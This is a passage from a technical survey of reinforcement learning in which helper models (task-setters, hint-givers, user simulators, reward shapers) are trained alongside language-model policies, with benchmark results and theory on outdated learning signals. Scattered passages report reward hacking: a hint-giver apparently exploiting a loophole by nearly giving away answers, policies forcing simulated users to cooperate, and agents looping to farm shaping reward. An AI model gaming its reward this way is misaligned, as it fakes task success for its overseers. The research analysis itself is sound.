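Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.5% accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks before training, 44.2% after training with a frozen task-setter, and 49.5% after co-training. With the frozen task-setter, the policy's success rate on the training questions quickly leveled off near 90%. Its accuracy on two of the benchmarks rose and then fell, so continued practice on the same kind of question wasted compute and did some harm. With co-training, the success rate on training questions eventually dipped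 a little as the questions got harder, but benchmark accuracy did not fall.

Harder questions may not explain the whole 5.3-point gap. Because the two roles share weights, co-training also gives the policy extra practice at searching. When Lu and colleagues trained the model only as a task-setter, its accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark still rose from 44.2% to 52.4%, close to the 54.8% of the full system. But on Bamboogle, which requires combining several facts, its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 32.0%. Without the validity check, the co-trained system's average works out at about 42.2%, lower than with a frozen task-setter.

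### Task-setters with their own weights

Training a task-setter with separate weights gives the policy no extra practice. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a task-setter in a system called PasoDoble, where both models start from the same base model. The task-setter reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes a question and its answer. The policy attempts the question several times and earns a point for each answer that matches the task-setter's. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the task-setter earns $1.1 - p$ plus a small bonus for novelty. It earns nothing if $p$ is 0.2 or less, or if the question is too similar to recent ones.

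The lower limit on $p$ is there because the task-setter's own answers are often wrong. GPT-5 mini agreed with 31% of the task-setter's answers on questions at or below the limit, and with 73% on questions that the policy solved more often but not every time.

The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks, in percent. The "before" column shows the policy's accuracy after a short supervised stage that taught both models the required format.

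| Base model | Before | Frozen task-setter | Co-trained task-setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

Co-training the task-setter did better than freezing it with all six base models, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. If freezing made no difference, co-training would come out ahead on all six by chance about once in 64 times. But training with a frozen task-setter still produced between half and nine-tenths of the improvement achieved with co-training.

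Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to saturation, where a frozen task-setter's questions stop getting harder or more varied and the policy soon has little to learn from them. More accurate rewards may also contribute, because a trained task-setter makes fewer mistakes. In a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of the task-setter's answers that GPT-5 mini confirmed rose from 50% to 59% over 200 steps. A task-setter trained first and then frozen would keep this advantage, and in a system called DARC, such a task-setter did better than a co-trained one.

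Co-training can also make a task-setter repetitive. When co-trained without the novelty reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy reached 34.7%, compared with 36.1% with a frozen task-setter. As with the validity check in Search Self-play, co-training was better than freezing only when a safeguard limited what the task-setter could be rewarded for.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested separately whether the task-setter needs to learn and whether the difficulty ratings need to stay current. The policies learn to call software tools correctly. A library of "skills" guides the task-setter and grows during training. Each skill contains instructions, examples and validity checks for one type of task. In each of five rounds, a copy of the policy attempts every candidate task ten times. The task-setter earns R-Zero's reward for medium difficulty if the task passes the checks, and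 the policy trains on 8,000 of the highest-scoring tasks.

The task-setter and the policy start from the same checkpoint, here Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but then train separately. The scores are averages over seven sets of tool-calling problems:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 60.2% |
| Full system | 66.7% |
| Frozen task-setter | 64.6% |
| Frozen difficulty rater | 63.7% |
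| Both frozen | 63.5% |

The policy kept learning in every version. Freezing both the task-setter and the copy of the policy that rates difficulty ("both frozen") led to a loss of 3.2 points, about half of the full system's improvement. The paper reports a loss of 2.1 points from freezing only the task-setter, but its seven scores for that version average 64.1%, which would make the loss 2.6 points. More than half of that loss comes from JavaScript problems, where accuracy fell by 10 points.

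Outdated difficulty ratings hurt performance more than an outdated task-setter does. A frozen task-setter still writes tasks of varying difficulty, and up-to-date ratings identify those the policy sometimes fails. With outdated ratings, training the task-setter added only 0.2 points. A developer with a frozen task-setter could therefore recover part of the loss by generating extra tasks and filtering them with the current policy. Co-training without the skill library reached 64.1%, so the library mattered about as much as training the task-setter.

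All three comparisons froze the task-setter before it had learned its role, so they measure the combined benefit of learning to write good problems and keeping up with the policy. To separate the two, one could freeze the task-setter from the end of a co-trained run and use it to train a new policy. The models in these ablations had at most 7 billion parameters, and the scores have no error bars for repeated training runs, so differences of a point or so may be noise. The effect of using larger models is also unclear, because a larger task-setter might start out better, but a larger policy might outgrow a frozen task-setter sooner. PasoDoble's largest gap was at 4 billion parameters, but one of its smallest was at 3 billion.

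### Hint-givers

Hints can go out of date faster than problems because they usually address a particular mistake. In HiLL, a system by Xia and colleagues, the hints would stay current to some extent even if the hint-giver's weights were frozen, because it reads a current failed attempt by the policy. Training also teaches the hint-giver which hints the policy can learn from.

HiLL's reward includes a discount for dependence on the hint. For a hinted answer $\tau$ to problem $q$ with hint $h$, this dependence is

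$$\rho = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)$$

It is large when the policy would hardly ever have written that answer without the hint. Let $\rho_c$ be the average over correct hinted answers, $p_h$ the success rate with the hint, and $p$ the success rate without it. Then Xia and colleagues prove that

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

If a hint raises the success rate to 50% and typically makes a correct answer ten times as probable, the policy must already solve the problem at least 5% of the time without the hint. Training on the hinted answers therefore reinforces solutions the policy could already produce without help.

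The reward uses a milder version of this quantity. It divides each answer's dependence by its number of tokens, giving an average $\hat\rho_c$, and multiplies the chance of a mixed group by $e^{-\hat\rho_c/0.3}$, with no discount if $\hat\rho_c$ is negative. For a 500-token answer with a total dependence of 50, the bound guarantees practically nothing, but the reward falls by only 28%. The theorem therefore motivates the reward but does not guarantee that a hint with a high reward will help.

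The candidate hints for each problem form their own GRPO group. Hints that leak the answer or break the format get a reward of −0.2. Each training step updates both the policy and the hint-giver. As the policy improves, problems it can now solve drop out of the hint-giver's training.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 24.6% on six math benchmarks with HiLL and 21.9% with ordinary GRPO, which uses no hints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% and 41.1%. Hints from an external teacher did no better than GRPO, at 21.5% for Llama and 41.0% for Qwen. Without the reward's discount for dependence on hints, HiLL fell to 23.7% and 42.7%, so the discount accounted for between a third and a half of its advantage over GRPO. There was no frozen hint-giver to compare against, so it is unknown how much of the advantage came from training the hint-giver. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO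 for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen.

A published example suggests that HiLL's trained hint-giver may also have learned to exploit a loophole. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25. The hint points to a useful triangle but adds that the calculation yields "a result just above 25". This nearly gives away the answer but probably incurs little discount, because it mainly affects the few tokens that state the result.

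Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, did compare frozen and changing versions of the same helper. Their helper, the teacher, supplies targets for each token the policy writes. It is a copy of the policy that also sees a reference solution. The policy writes a solution of $m$ tokens, and at each position $t$ the teacher gives a probability distribution $q_t$ over the next token. Training moves the policy's own distribution $p_t$ toward it by minimizing

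$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

The teacher has no training objective of its own. It keeps its initial weights in the frozen arm and takes on the policy's new weights after every update in the other arm, where it improves only because the policy does.

| Model | Frozen teacher | Changing teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.99% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.28% | 60.00% |

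These are average accuracies on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each, with 12 attempts per problem. The frozen runs improved briefly and then got worse. In incorrect solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model, Yin and colleagues found that the frozen teacher gave a 94.5% probability to stopping at the end of the solution, even though it had been given the correct one. Where the model had begun to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", the teacher gave that word a probability of only 22.0%. The policy was becoming more likely to check its work, but the frozen teacher trained it to stop. In a run with a changing teacher, the teacher's probability of stopping after a wrong solution fell from 90.4% to 41.3% over 200 steps.

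The size of this effect depends heavily on the setting. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and Yin and colleagues trained and tested with it switched off. Switching it on raises the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from 19.5% to 62.1%, and the 4-billion one from 17.6% to 60.0%, the same score the 4-billion model reached when trained with a changing teacher. The trained models' answers also grew about as long as those in thinking mode. The frozen teacher was mostly preventing the policy from recovering an ability it already had. That is a real loss, but freezing the teacher might hurt a model that already reasons at length much less.

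This objection applies less to the results for Gemma-4-12B-IT, whose answers hardly got longer. A changing teacher raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 62.0%, while an earlier method with a frozen teacher lowered it to 51.0%. But the earlier method also places the reference solution differently in the teacher's prompt, so freezing may not account for the whole difference.

A frozen hint-giver can be enough when the right hint depends more on the task than on the policy's weights. In *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the policies control a robot in simulated kitchens. They perform single skills fairly reliably but get stuck in longer tasks. Once stuck, they made no progress over the next 320 steps in 97% of continuations. The hint-giver, an off-the-shelf vision-language model (Qwen3.8-27B), uses the camera images to pick the next unfinished step, such as turning on the stove, from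 a fixed list.

In these stuck states, the correct instruction made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete the next step. The frozen coach achieved 91% of the gain from an oracle that always knew which step came next. Tao and colleagues did not compare it with a co-trained coach, but one choosing from the same list could add at most the remaining 9%.

They then collected the policy's successful runs with the coach, replaced each hint with the original task instruction, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Success without a coach on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 56.8%. It reached 59.3% when the coach had read a text description of the scene instead of images during data collection. Fine-tuning on the same amount of data from the policy's unassisted successes raised the success rate to 51.9%, and fine-tuning on additional human demonstrations raised it to 49.4%. The advantage over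 both alternatives held with a second training seed.

The coach had little opportunity to go stale because it gave its hints before fine-tuning began, while the policy's weights were fixed. It did make mistakes, and using it throughout every episode, without fine-tuning, lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%. Keeping only successful runs prevented most of the harm from reaching the policy. Repeating the cycle many times would be a harder test of whether a frozen coach remains good enough.

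### Simulated partners

With a simulated partner, the policy's success depends on how the partner reacts. The blog post *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* warns that if an adversarial prompt can force a simulated user to cooperate, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will find it, even if people would not cooperate in response. This is much like exploiting a scorer. Even if every reply is realistic, a simulator can also skew the policy's training by giving one kind of reply too often.

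Suppose a policy is learning to persuade people to donate to charity. An emotional appeal works on 90% of one group and 10% of another, while a factual argument works on 70% of each. The first group makes up 60% of real users but 95% of the simulator's conversations.

| Users | Emotional appeal | Factual argument |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 58% | 70% |
| Simulated | 86% | 70% |

Training with the simulator favors the emotional appeal whenever the first group makes up more than 75% of the simulated users, even though the factual argument works better on real people. The policy also becomes less varied. Once it always makes the emotional appeal, it no longer tries the factual argument, so further training with the same simulator would not correct it.

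Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call this problem simulator collapse and give a theoretical account of it. A language model that plays the user tends to respond in one dominant way. A policy trained against it learns a narrow strategy that exploits this pattern and transfers poorly to other simulators and to people. *Verbalized Sampling* traces the lack of variety partly to post-training preference data, because human raters systematically favor familiar text.

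Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Verbalized Sampling, keeps the simulator's weights frozen. The simulator writes out a distribution of possible replies and draws one from it, instead of giving its most typical reply almost every time. The second trains the policy together with a population of simulators that also learn. They ran tests on three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, in which the policy asks for charitable donations; τ²-bench, which combines conversation with tool use; and CooperBench, which requires agents to cooperate.

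Compared with training against a single frozen simulator, sampling from it more variedly improved success with unfamiliar partners by up to 9%, and co-training with a population of simulators improved it by up to 14%. A study with people found similar gains. Both methods also kept the policy's strategies varied. The two percentages are best cases, possibly from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't measure what co-training adds. The co-trained arm also differs from the baseline in both the number of simulators and whether they learn. Still, a gain of up to 9% with frozen weights suggests that lack of variety causes a good part of the problem.

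Researchers who study teamwork in games have also trained policies with varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a baseline in *PopGen* (2026), adds checkpoints from earlier in the partners' training so that the policy trains with partners of different skill levels. *PopGen* tests each policy with partners it did not train with.

Such tests matter because performance with the training partner can be misleading. In an exploratory experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks, one with a frozen gpt-oss-20b simulator and the other with a frozen gpt-oss-120b simulator. After four epochs, each policy outscored the other when tested with its own training simulator, by 3.9 points with the smaller simulator and 8.8 with the larger. Each score comes from one training run and 34 tasks attempted three times, so the 3.9-point difference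 amounts to about four conversations. The ranking also depended on when training stopped.

A frozen simulator can do well if its developers first train it to behave like people. *MIMESIS* reports that a fixed GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Leading commercial models in the user's role made the task easier because they were more cooperative than people, and the agent succeeded in 82% to 84% of conversations. Two Qwen models with no training for the role made it harder, and the agent's success rate fell about 15 points below its rate with real users. With simulators built for the role, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with real users by at most 10.3 points.

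The 9-billion-parameter MIMESIS simulator was trained on human conversations and users' own reports of why they wrote each message, and to reproduce 13 common behaviors, such as changing requirements midway or failing to answer a clarifying question. Its developers then froze it and trained agents with it in eight environments. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators that neither group had used in training.

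Both simulators were frozen, so the result is about how to prepare a frozen simulator and does not show whether training it further during the policy's run would help. It does show that a policy trained with a single frozen simulator can transfer to others if that simulator already behaves in enough of the ways that people do. The nine test users were language models, but the human study by Suh and colleagues had a similar result, with the simulator fine-tuned on real conversations producing the better assistant.

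## Why each model's learning signal goes stale when both learn

Co-training keeps the helper from falling behind the policy, but it makes both models' updates slightly out of date. Each model's gradient gives the direction to change its weights, given the other model's current weights. When both models change, each update is based on the other's old weights.

In the earlier notation, the helper follows the gradient $\nabla_\phi J_{\text{helper}}(\theta, \phi)$. If the policy's weights change by $\Delta\theta$ in the meantime, the gradient that suits the new policy is approximately

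$$\nabla_\phi J_{\text{helper}}(\theta,\phi) + \nabla_\theta \nabla_\phi J_{\text{helper}}(\theta,\phi)\,\Delta\theta$$

The second term is missing from the helper's learning signal. It grows with the size of the policy's step and with how strongly the helper's objective depends on the policy. This dependence is weak for a verifier that learns from reference answers, because a policy update changes the mix of solutions but not whether a given solution is correct. It is much stronger for a task-setter rewarded for medium-difficulty tasks, because the policy's success rate defines that reward. The error does the most damage when the helper is close to its optimum, because the first term is then small and the second can reverse the signal's direction.

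### A toy model of the moving target

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, study this reversal in a model with one number for each side. The policy has an ability $a$, a question has a difficulty $\tau$, and the policy solves the question with probability $\sigma(a - \tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The task-setter's reward is

$$-\left|\sigma(a-\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is highest, at zero, when difficulty equals ability. Apart from scale, this is R-Zero's reward for medium difficulty.

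Suppose the policy's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.2. The policy solves 45% of them, so they are a little too hard, and the task-setter lowers the difficulty to 0.1. Meanwhile, training raises the policy's ability to 0.5.

| Question difficulty | Reward with the old policy | Reward with the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.050 | −0.074 |
| 0.1 | −0.025 | −0.099 |

The easier questions are an improvement for the old policy. But the new policy already solves 57% of the original questions and 60% of the easier ones, so the task-setter has made the questions easier when they needed to be harder.

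Theorem 1 of *DARC* generalizes the example. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which difficulty exceeds ability, and $\eta$ the policy's gain in one round. If the questions cluster tightly around a difficulty with $0 < \delta < \eta$, then any sufficiently small gradient step that raises the task-setter's current reward lowers its reward in the next round. This happens even without noise or a large learning rate. The gradient points toward easier questions because the current ones are too hard for the policy before its update. After the update they are too easy, so making them even easier lowers the reward.

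The condition on $\delta$ is narrow, however. The gradient reverses only when the questions are too hard by less than the policy gains in one update. If they are too hard by more than that, they are still too hard after the update, and making them easier was right. If they were already too easy, the policy's progress gives more reason to make them harder.

The theorem also doesn't show that training diverges. Suppose the task-setter in the example always moves difficulty by 0.1 and the policy always gains 0.5. The questions are 0.4 too easy after the first round, 0.8 too easy after the second, and so on. The reversal happens only once. Every gradient after the first correctly points toward harder questions, but the task-setter's steps are too small to keep up with the policy.

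With steps of 0.7, the reversal recurs. If the questions start 0.1 too hard, the task-setter makes them easier just as the policy improves, which leaves them 1.1 too easy. The gap then shrinks by 0.2 per round until the questions are again 0.1 too hard, and the pattern repeats every seven rounds. The policy's success rate moves between about 48% and 75%, so training becomes less efficient, but the gap doesn't keep growing. Both sequences also assume that the policy gains the same amount from any question. This is optimistic because questions that are far too easy teach it little.

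### What happened when R-Zero's training was repeated

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two models in whole phases rather than single steps. The task-setter trains against a frozen policy, and the policy then trains on questions from the frozen task-setter. Each model therefore has time to adapt to the other's latest version, but by the end of a phase that version may be far out of date.

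Fan and colleagues reproduced this loop and tested each policy checkpoint on the questions from each task-setter checkpoint, using DeepSeek-3.2's answers as the reference. If both models were improving steadily, later task-setters would write harder questions for any given policy, and later policies would do better on any given set of questions. Neither pattern held consistently. The third task-setter's questions were harder than before, the fourth's were easier for every policy, and the fifth's were harder again. When policies faced the questions from their own round, their accuracy averaged about 0.443 and showed no trend toward 0.5.

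The average of 0.443 is compatible with a task-setter that hits its 50% target exactly. R-Zero's reward measures how often the policy agrees with its own majority answer, while the grid measures agreement with DeepSeek's answers. Suppose the policy agrees with its majority answer 50% of the time on every question, and the majority answer is correct for 70% of the questions. The policy's accuracy would then be at least 35%. Correct minority answers on the other questions could raise it to at most 50%.

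The swing in difficulty is better evidence, and it resembles the version of the toy model with large steps, but other measurements don't show a reversal. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, with GPT-4o supplying the reference answers. The policy from the first round solved 59%, 53% and 47% of them, respectively, so the questions became steadily harder. Their data stop after the third task-setter, and Fan and colleagues found the reversal with the fourth, so both results can be right. *D²Evo* (2026), which compares its own task-setter with R-Zero's, found that the difficulty of R-Zero's questions quickly leveled off.

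The average math score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A moving target could explain the drop, but so could poor training data. Huang and colleagues found that the majority answers were correct for 79% of the questions in the first round and 63% in the third. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of first-round questions valid, but only 39.5% of fifth-round questions.

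*Questioning the Questions* also trained the same base model on R-Zero's questions and on a repaired version of the same data. The model averaged 49.9% on seven math benchmarks with the repaired questions and 46.5% with the originals. The task-setter didn't change during either run, so changes in it cannot explain that gap. Staleness also seems unlikely to outweigh the benefits of a learning task-setter in the early rounds, since R-Zero beat its own version with an untrained, frozen task-setter by 1.5 to 4.9 points on math.

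### DARC's remedy

DARC, the system that Fan and colleagues propose, trains the task-setter before the policy starts learning. The task-setter receives a document and a target success rate $s^*$ of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question based on the document. A fixed base model attempts the question eight times. If its success rate is $\hat s$, the task-setter earns

$$1 - |\hat s - s^*|$$

or −1 if another language model judges that the question is not grounded in the document. Since the base model never changes, neither does the objective, and the reversal in Theorem 1 cannot occur.

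DARC then freezes the task-setter, has it generate up to 60,000 questions, and trains the policy on them from easy to hard. The answers used to score the policy come from a majority vote by a copy of the policy that can read the source document, while the policy has to answer without it. This copy shares the policy's weights and changes with every update, so DARC removes the moving target from the task-setter, but its scorer still changes during the run.

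The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematical and general reasoning, in percent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 | 24.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 | 35.5 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 | – |
| SPICE | 50.2 | 53.9 | 38.4 |
| DARC | 52.2 | 56.3 | 40.6 |

DARC scores higher than every co-trained system in the table, but most of those systems differ from it in more than when the task-setter is trained. R-Zero uses no documents, and Absolute Zero trains only on code. Fan and colleagues took the scores for R-Zero, Absolute Zero and R-Few from the R-Few paper by Yu and colleagues.

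Access to the documents matters a lot. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only to predict the text of the same documents, its average rose to about 48.9%, higher than R-Zero's. The same training brought the 8-billion-parameter model to about 52.2%, reproducing a smaller part of DARC's gain.

SPICE is the closest comparison. Like DARC, it writes questions from documents, but it co-trains its task-setter. Fan and colleagues ran SPICE themselves with DARC's prompts and documents, and DARC led by 2.0 to 2.4 points. Even this lead may not come from a stationary objective. When an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B replaced DARC's trained task-setter, the smaller policy still averaged about 50.9%, so roughly a third of the lead remained with a task-setter that had not been trained for the role. The missing experiment would keep updating DARC's task-setter against the current policy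 and leave everything else unchanged.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence on whether a task-setter has to change along with its policy. The 8-billion-parameter policy did almost as well with questions written for the 4-billion one (70.9% on math and 37.5% on general reasoning) as with questions written for itself (71.1% and 37.8%). The split into easy, medium and hard questions was also consistent across several models. If difficulty is mostly a property of the question, a frozen task-setter that covers a wide enough range can serve a changing policy for some time. A policy that improved enough would still run out of hard questions, because the base model already solves questions at DARC's hardest level 20% of the time.

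A task-setter can also keep learning, with an objective that accounts for how the policy will change. *INFUSER* (2026) defines the task-setter's objective on the policy after one update on the new questions, and the reward depends on how much that update improves performance on a target set of problems. In the toy model, looking ahead in this way would have shown that the questions were about to become too easy. *CompassPlay* (2026) similarly replaces the usual reward, based on the current success rate, with one based on how a task changes the policy.

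### When alternating training damages the policy

In the toy model, a stale update only wastes effort, but *JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the policy lost much of its ability. The helper in that paper, called the Engineer, is a language model that writes a harness, the program that surrounds a model while it acts as an agent. A harness can, for example, track what the agent has done and suggest what to do next. The policy acts within the harness, and both models earn the same reward when the policy completes the task, so any trouble comes from the timing of their updates rather than from conflicting goals.

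The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With long alternating phases, the success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5% after the first stage, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5%.

Both the policy and the harness changed between stages, so these scores alone don't show which one caused the problem. Wu and colleagues therefore kept the second-stage harness fixed and ran it with the policies from the second and third stages. They also ran both policies without a learned harness.

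| Policy | No harness | Second-stage harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 |
| Third stage | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

With the fixed harness, success fell by 47.5 points between the earlier policy and the later one. Without the harness, it still fell by 34.5 points, so that part of the drop is a loss of ability in the policy. The other 13.0 points are a loss of compatibility, since the same harness code hurt the later policy more than the earlier one.

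One task shows how an unchanged harness can become more harmful as the policy changes. The agent had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. Because of a bug, the harness looked for the last action in the wrong place, so it did not register that the sponge was already clean and kept directing the agent to find and clean it. The earlier policy still finished the task in 14 turns with the harness. The later policy also finished in 14 turns without the harness, but with it kept looping until it reached the 50-turn limit.

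The Engineer seems to have repaired most of the mismatch in its next phase, but the damage to the policy remained. The third-stage policy scored 48.5% with the new harness from its own stage, about the same as with no harness. Wu and colleagues suggest that misleading guidance spoiled the experience the policy learned from, and that a weaker policy and a worse harness may then have reinforced each other. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the experiments didn't include training a policy under a deliberately outdated harness.

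JoMoHa updates both models in short rounds and coordinates them in four ways. Each model has a critic, a network that predicts that model's expected reward. The critics receive information about the training version and the conditions of the current attempt. Normalizing separately for each role keeps the critics' targets on a comparable scale. The schedule repeats two joint rounds and one round in which only the policy learns.

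The fourth addition corrects for staleness directly. Both models learn from recorded attempts, and a record loses relevance once the partner has changed. JoMoHa multiplies the Engineer's advantage by

$$w = \frac{\text{probability of the policy's recorded actions under its current weights}}{\text{their probability when the attempt took place}}$$

and treats the policy's advantage in the same way, using the Engineer's output. If the current policy is half as likely to act as it did in the record, the Engineer learns half as much from it. The weight always stays between 0.5 and 2, so a single attempt cannot dominate.

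| Training on ALFWorld | Final success |
|---|---|
| Long alternating phases | 31.5% |
| Joint updates without coordination | 88.5% |
| Policy only, no harness | 89.5% |
| Policy with a frozen Engineer | 90.5% |
| Joint updates with one form of coordination | 91.5–92.5% |
| Joint updates with all four | 97.0% |

Short joint rounds avoided the collapse, but without coordination they did no better than freezing the Engineer. The percentages are consistent with 200 test tasks, so a two-point gap is about four tasks, and only the full method's lead is large.

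That lead is weaker evidence about helpers that are removed after training, because JoMoHa keeps a saved harness at deployment, so part of the Engineer's work is still there when the policy is tested. The scores without a harness are the closest match to a removed helper. On that measure, the policy from the full method reached 91.5%, compared with 89.5% for a policy trained with no harness. Most of JoMoHa's advantage is in the saved harness rather than the policy's weights. But the fall from 82.5% to 48.0% without a harness applies fully when the helper is removed.

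### Shaping rewards that change during training

Some helpers add to the task's reward instead of replacing it. A shaping reward gives an agent credit for progress before it completes the task, and one standard form comes with a guarantee that it won't change which policy is best. The helper assigns each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, roughly how promising the state is, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

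$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state always has potential zero, every policy that starts in $s_0$ gets the same total shaping reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so adding it does not change how the policies rank.

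The cancellation requires a state's potential to be the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. Take $\gamma = 1$ and two states, A with potential 0 and B with potential 1. The agent gains 1 by moving from A to B and loses 1 by moving back, so the round trip nets zero. If the helper lowers B's potential to 0.4 while the agent is there, the agent loses only 0.4 on the way back and nets 0.6. A policy that walks back and forth at the right moments can then score higher than one that does the task.

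Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the potential has to stay fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the guarantee survives a changing potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out when each is right. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee holds if the agent uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

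$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

In the example, entering B would then add 0.4 to the reward and leaving it would subtract 0.4. The proof doesn't cover stored rewards that mix potentials from different times. It also doesn't carry over to the original task if the potential depends on the learner's changing state, such as its current value estimates. One method that learned its potential during training changed which policy was best. Even where the theorem applies, it covers only which policy is best, not whether a learner will find that policy while the reward is changing.

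Keddouri and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. A small language model turned written instructions into weights for five features of the state, such as how well a team covers its targets, and the weighted sum served as the potential. The language model itself was frozen. Its output still drifted, because the instructions changed during training and its answers varied at random, so freezing a helper's weights doesn't guarantee a stationary reward. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The scores are average success rates over five training runs:

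| Shaping reward | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 0.1% |
| New weights every episode | 15.2% | 95.0% |
| Weights fixed within each phase | 84.1% | 94.4% |
| Smoothed weights | 86.7% | 95.9% |

The smoothed version moved only a fifth of the way toward the language model's latest weights in each episode. In Simple Spread, changing the weights every episode was disastrous even though the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the task's own reward. In Level-Based Foraging, where agents almost never succeed without shaping, these changes did no harm.

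The loop between A and B cannot explain the failure on its own, because the weights changed only between episodes, so all the potentials within an episode came from the same weights. But the agents learned from a memory of 5,000 past episodes, each with rewards computed using the weights at the time. Their value estimates could combine a move into B from one episode with a move out of B from another, which brings the mismatch back. Outdated rewards don't always cause a collapse, though. With a different learning algorithm that also used stored episodes, the same drift lowered success in Simple Spread only from 80.0% to 75.2%.

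GRPO usually scores fresh answers, which avoids most of this problem. But many language-model scorers supply the whole reward instead of adding to a known one. Bahrpeyma points out that the guarantee of preserving the task reward's best policy is then undefined, because there is no separate task reward.

### Letting the helper learn much faster

A moving target is harmless if the helper can keep up with it. Suppose each policy update shifts the helper's ideal weights by $\varepsilon$, and the helper then closes a fraction $k$ of the gap. The gap settles at

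$$\frac{1-k}{k}\,\varepsilon$$

With $k = 0.1$ and a shift of 0.01 per step, the helper stays 0.09 behind. If the policy learns ten times more slowly, the gap shrinks to 0.009. The gap depends on how fast the two models learn relative to each other, so slowing the policy can reduce it as effectively as speeding up the helper.

*Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) gives the classical setup from two-timescale theory, in which a slow learner with step size $\alpha_n$ is coupled to a fast learner with step size $\beta_n$, and the ratio $\alpha_n/\beta_n$ goes to zero. The slow learner is almost fixed while the fast learner updates, so the fast learner settles close to its best response. That response is then effectively a function of the slow learner's weights. If the helper is the fast learner, the policy is in effect training against a helper that has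 already adapted to it.

Actor-critic training, one of the most widely used kinds of reinforcement learning, relies on this argument. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a co-trained helper that should predict the policy's rewards, which change whenever the policy does. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis applied two-timescale theory to actor-critic algorithms in which the critic learns faster than the actor. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a broad class of two-timescale updates converges if the fast learner has a single stable resting point for each setting of the slow learner, and the slow learner then has one too.

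The argument can extend to opponents. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied zero-sum games in which two players learn by policy gradients and see only the game's state and their own actions and rewards. They proved that the players reach an equilibrium if their learning rates follow a two-timescale rule, and that some such rule is necessary. Without it, the players may keep circling the equilibrium.

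A critic fits the theory unusually well because, for a fixed policy, each situation has one correct expected reward, which the critic can learn from the rewards the policy earns. Other helpers may have no single best response, or their best response may be useless for training. For example, many sets of questions have a success rate of one half. A discriminator that fully adapts to a weak policy may give it little guidance, as in the run where Chi and colleagues skipped the policy's warm-up.

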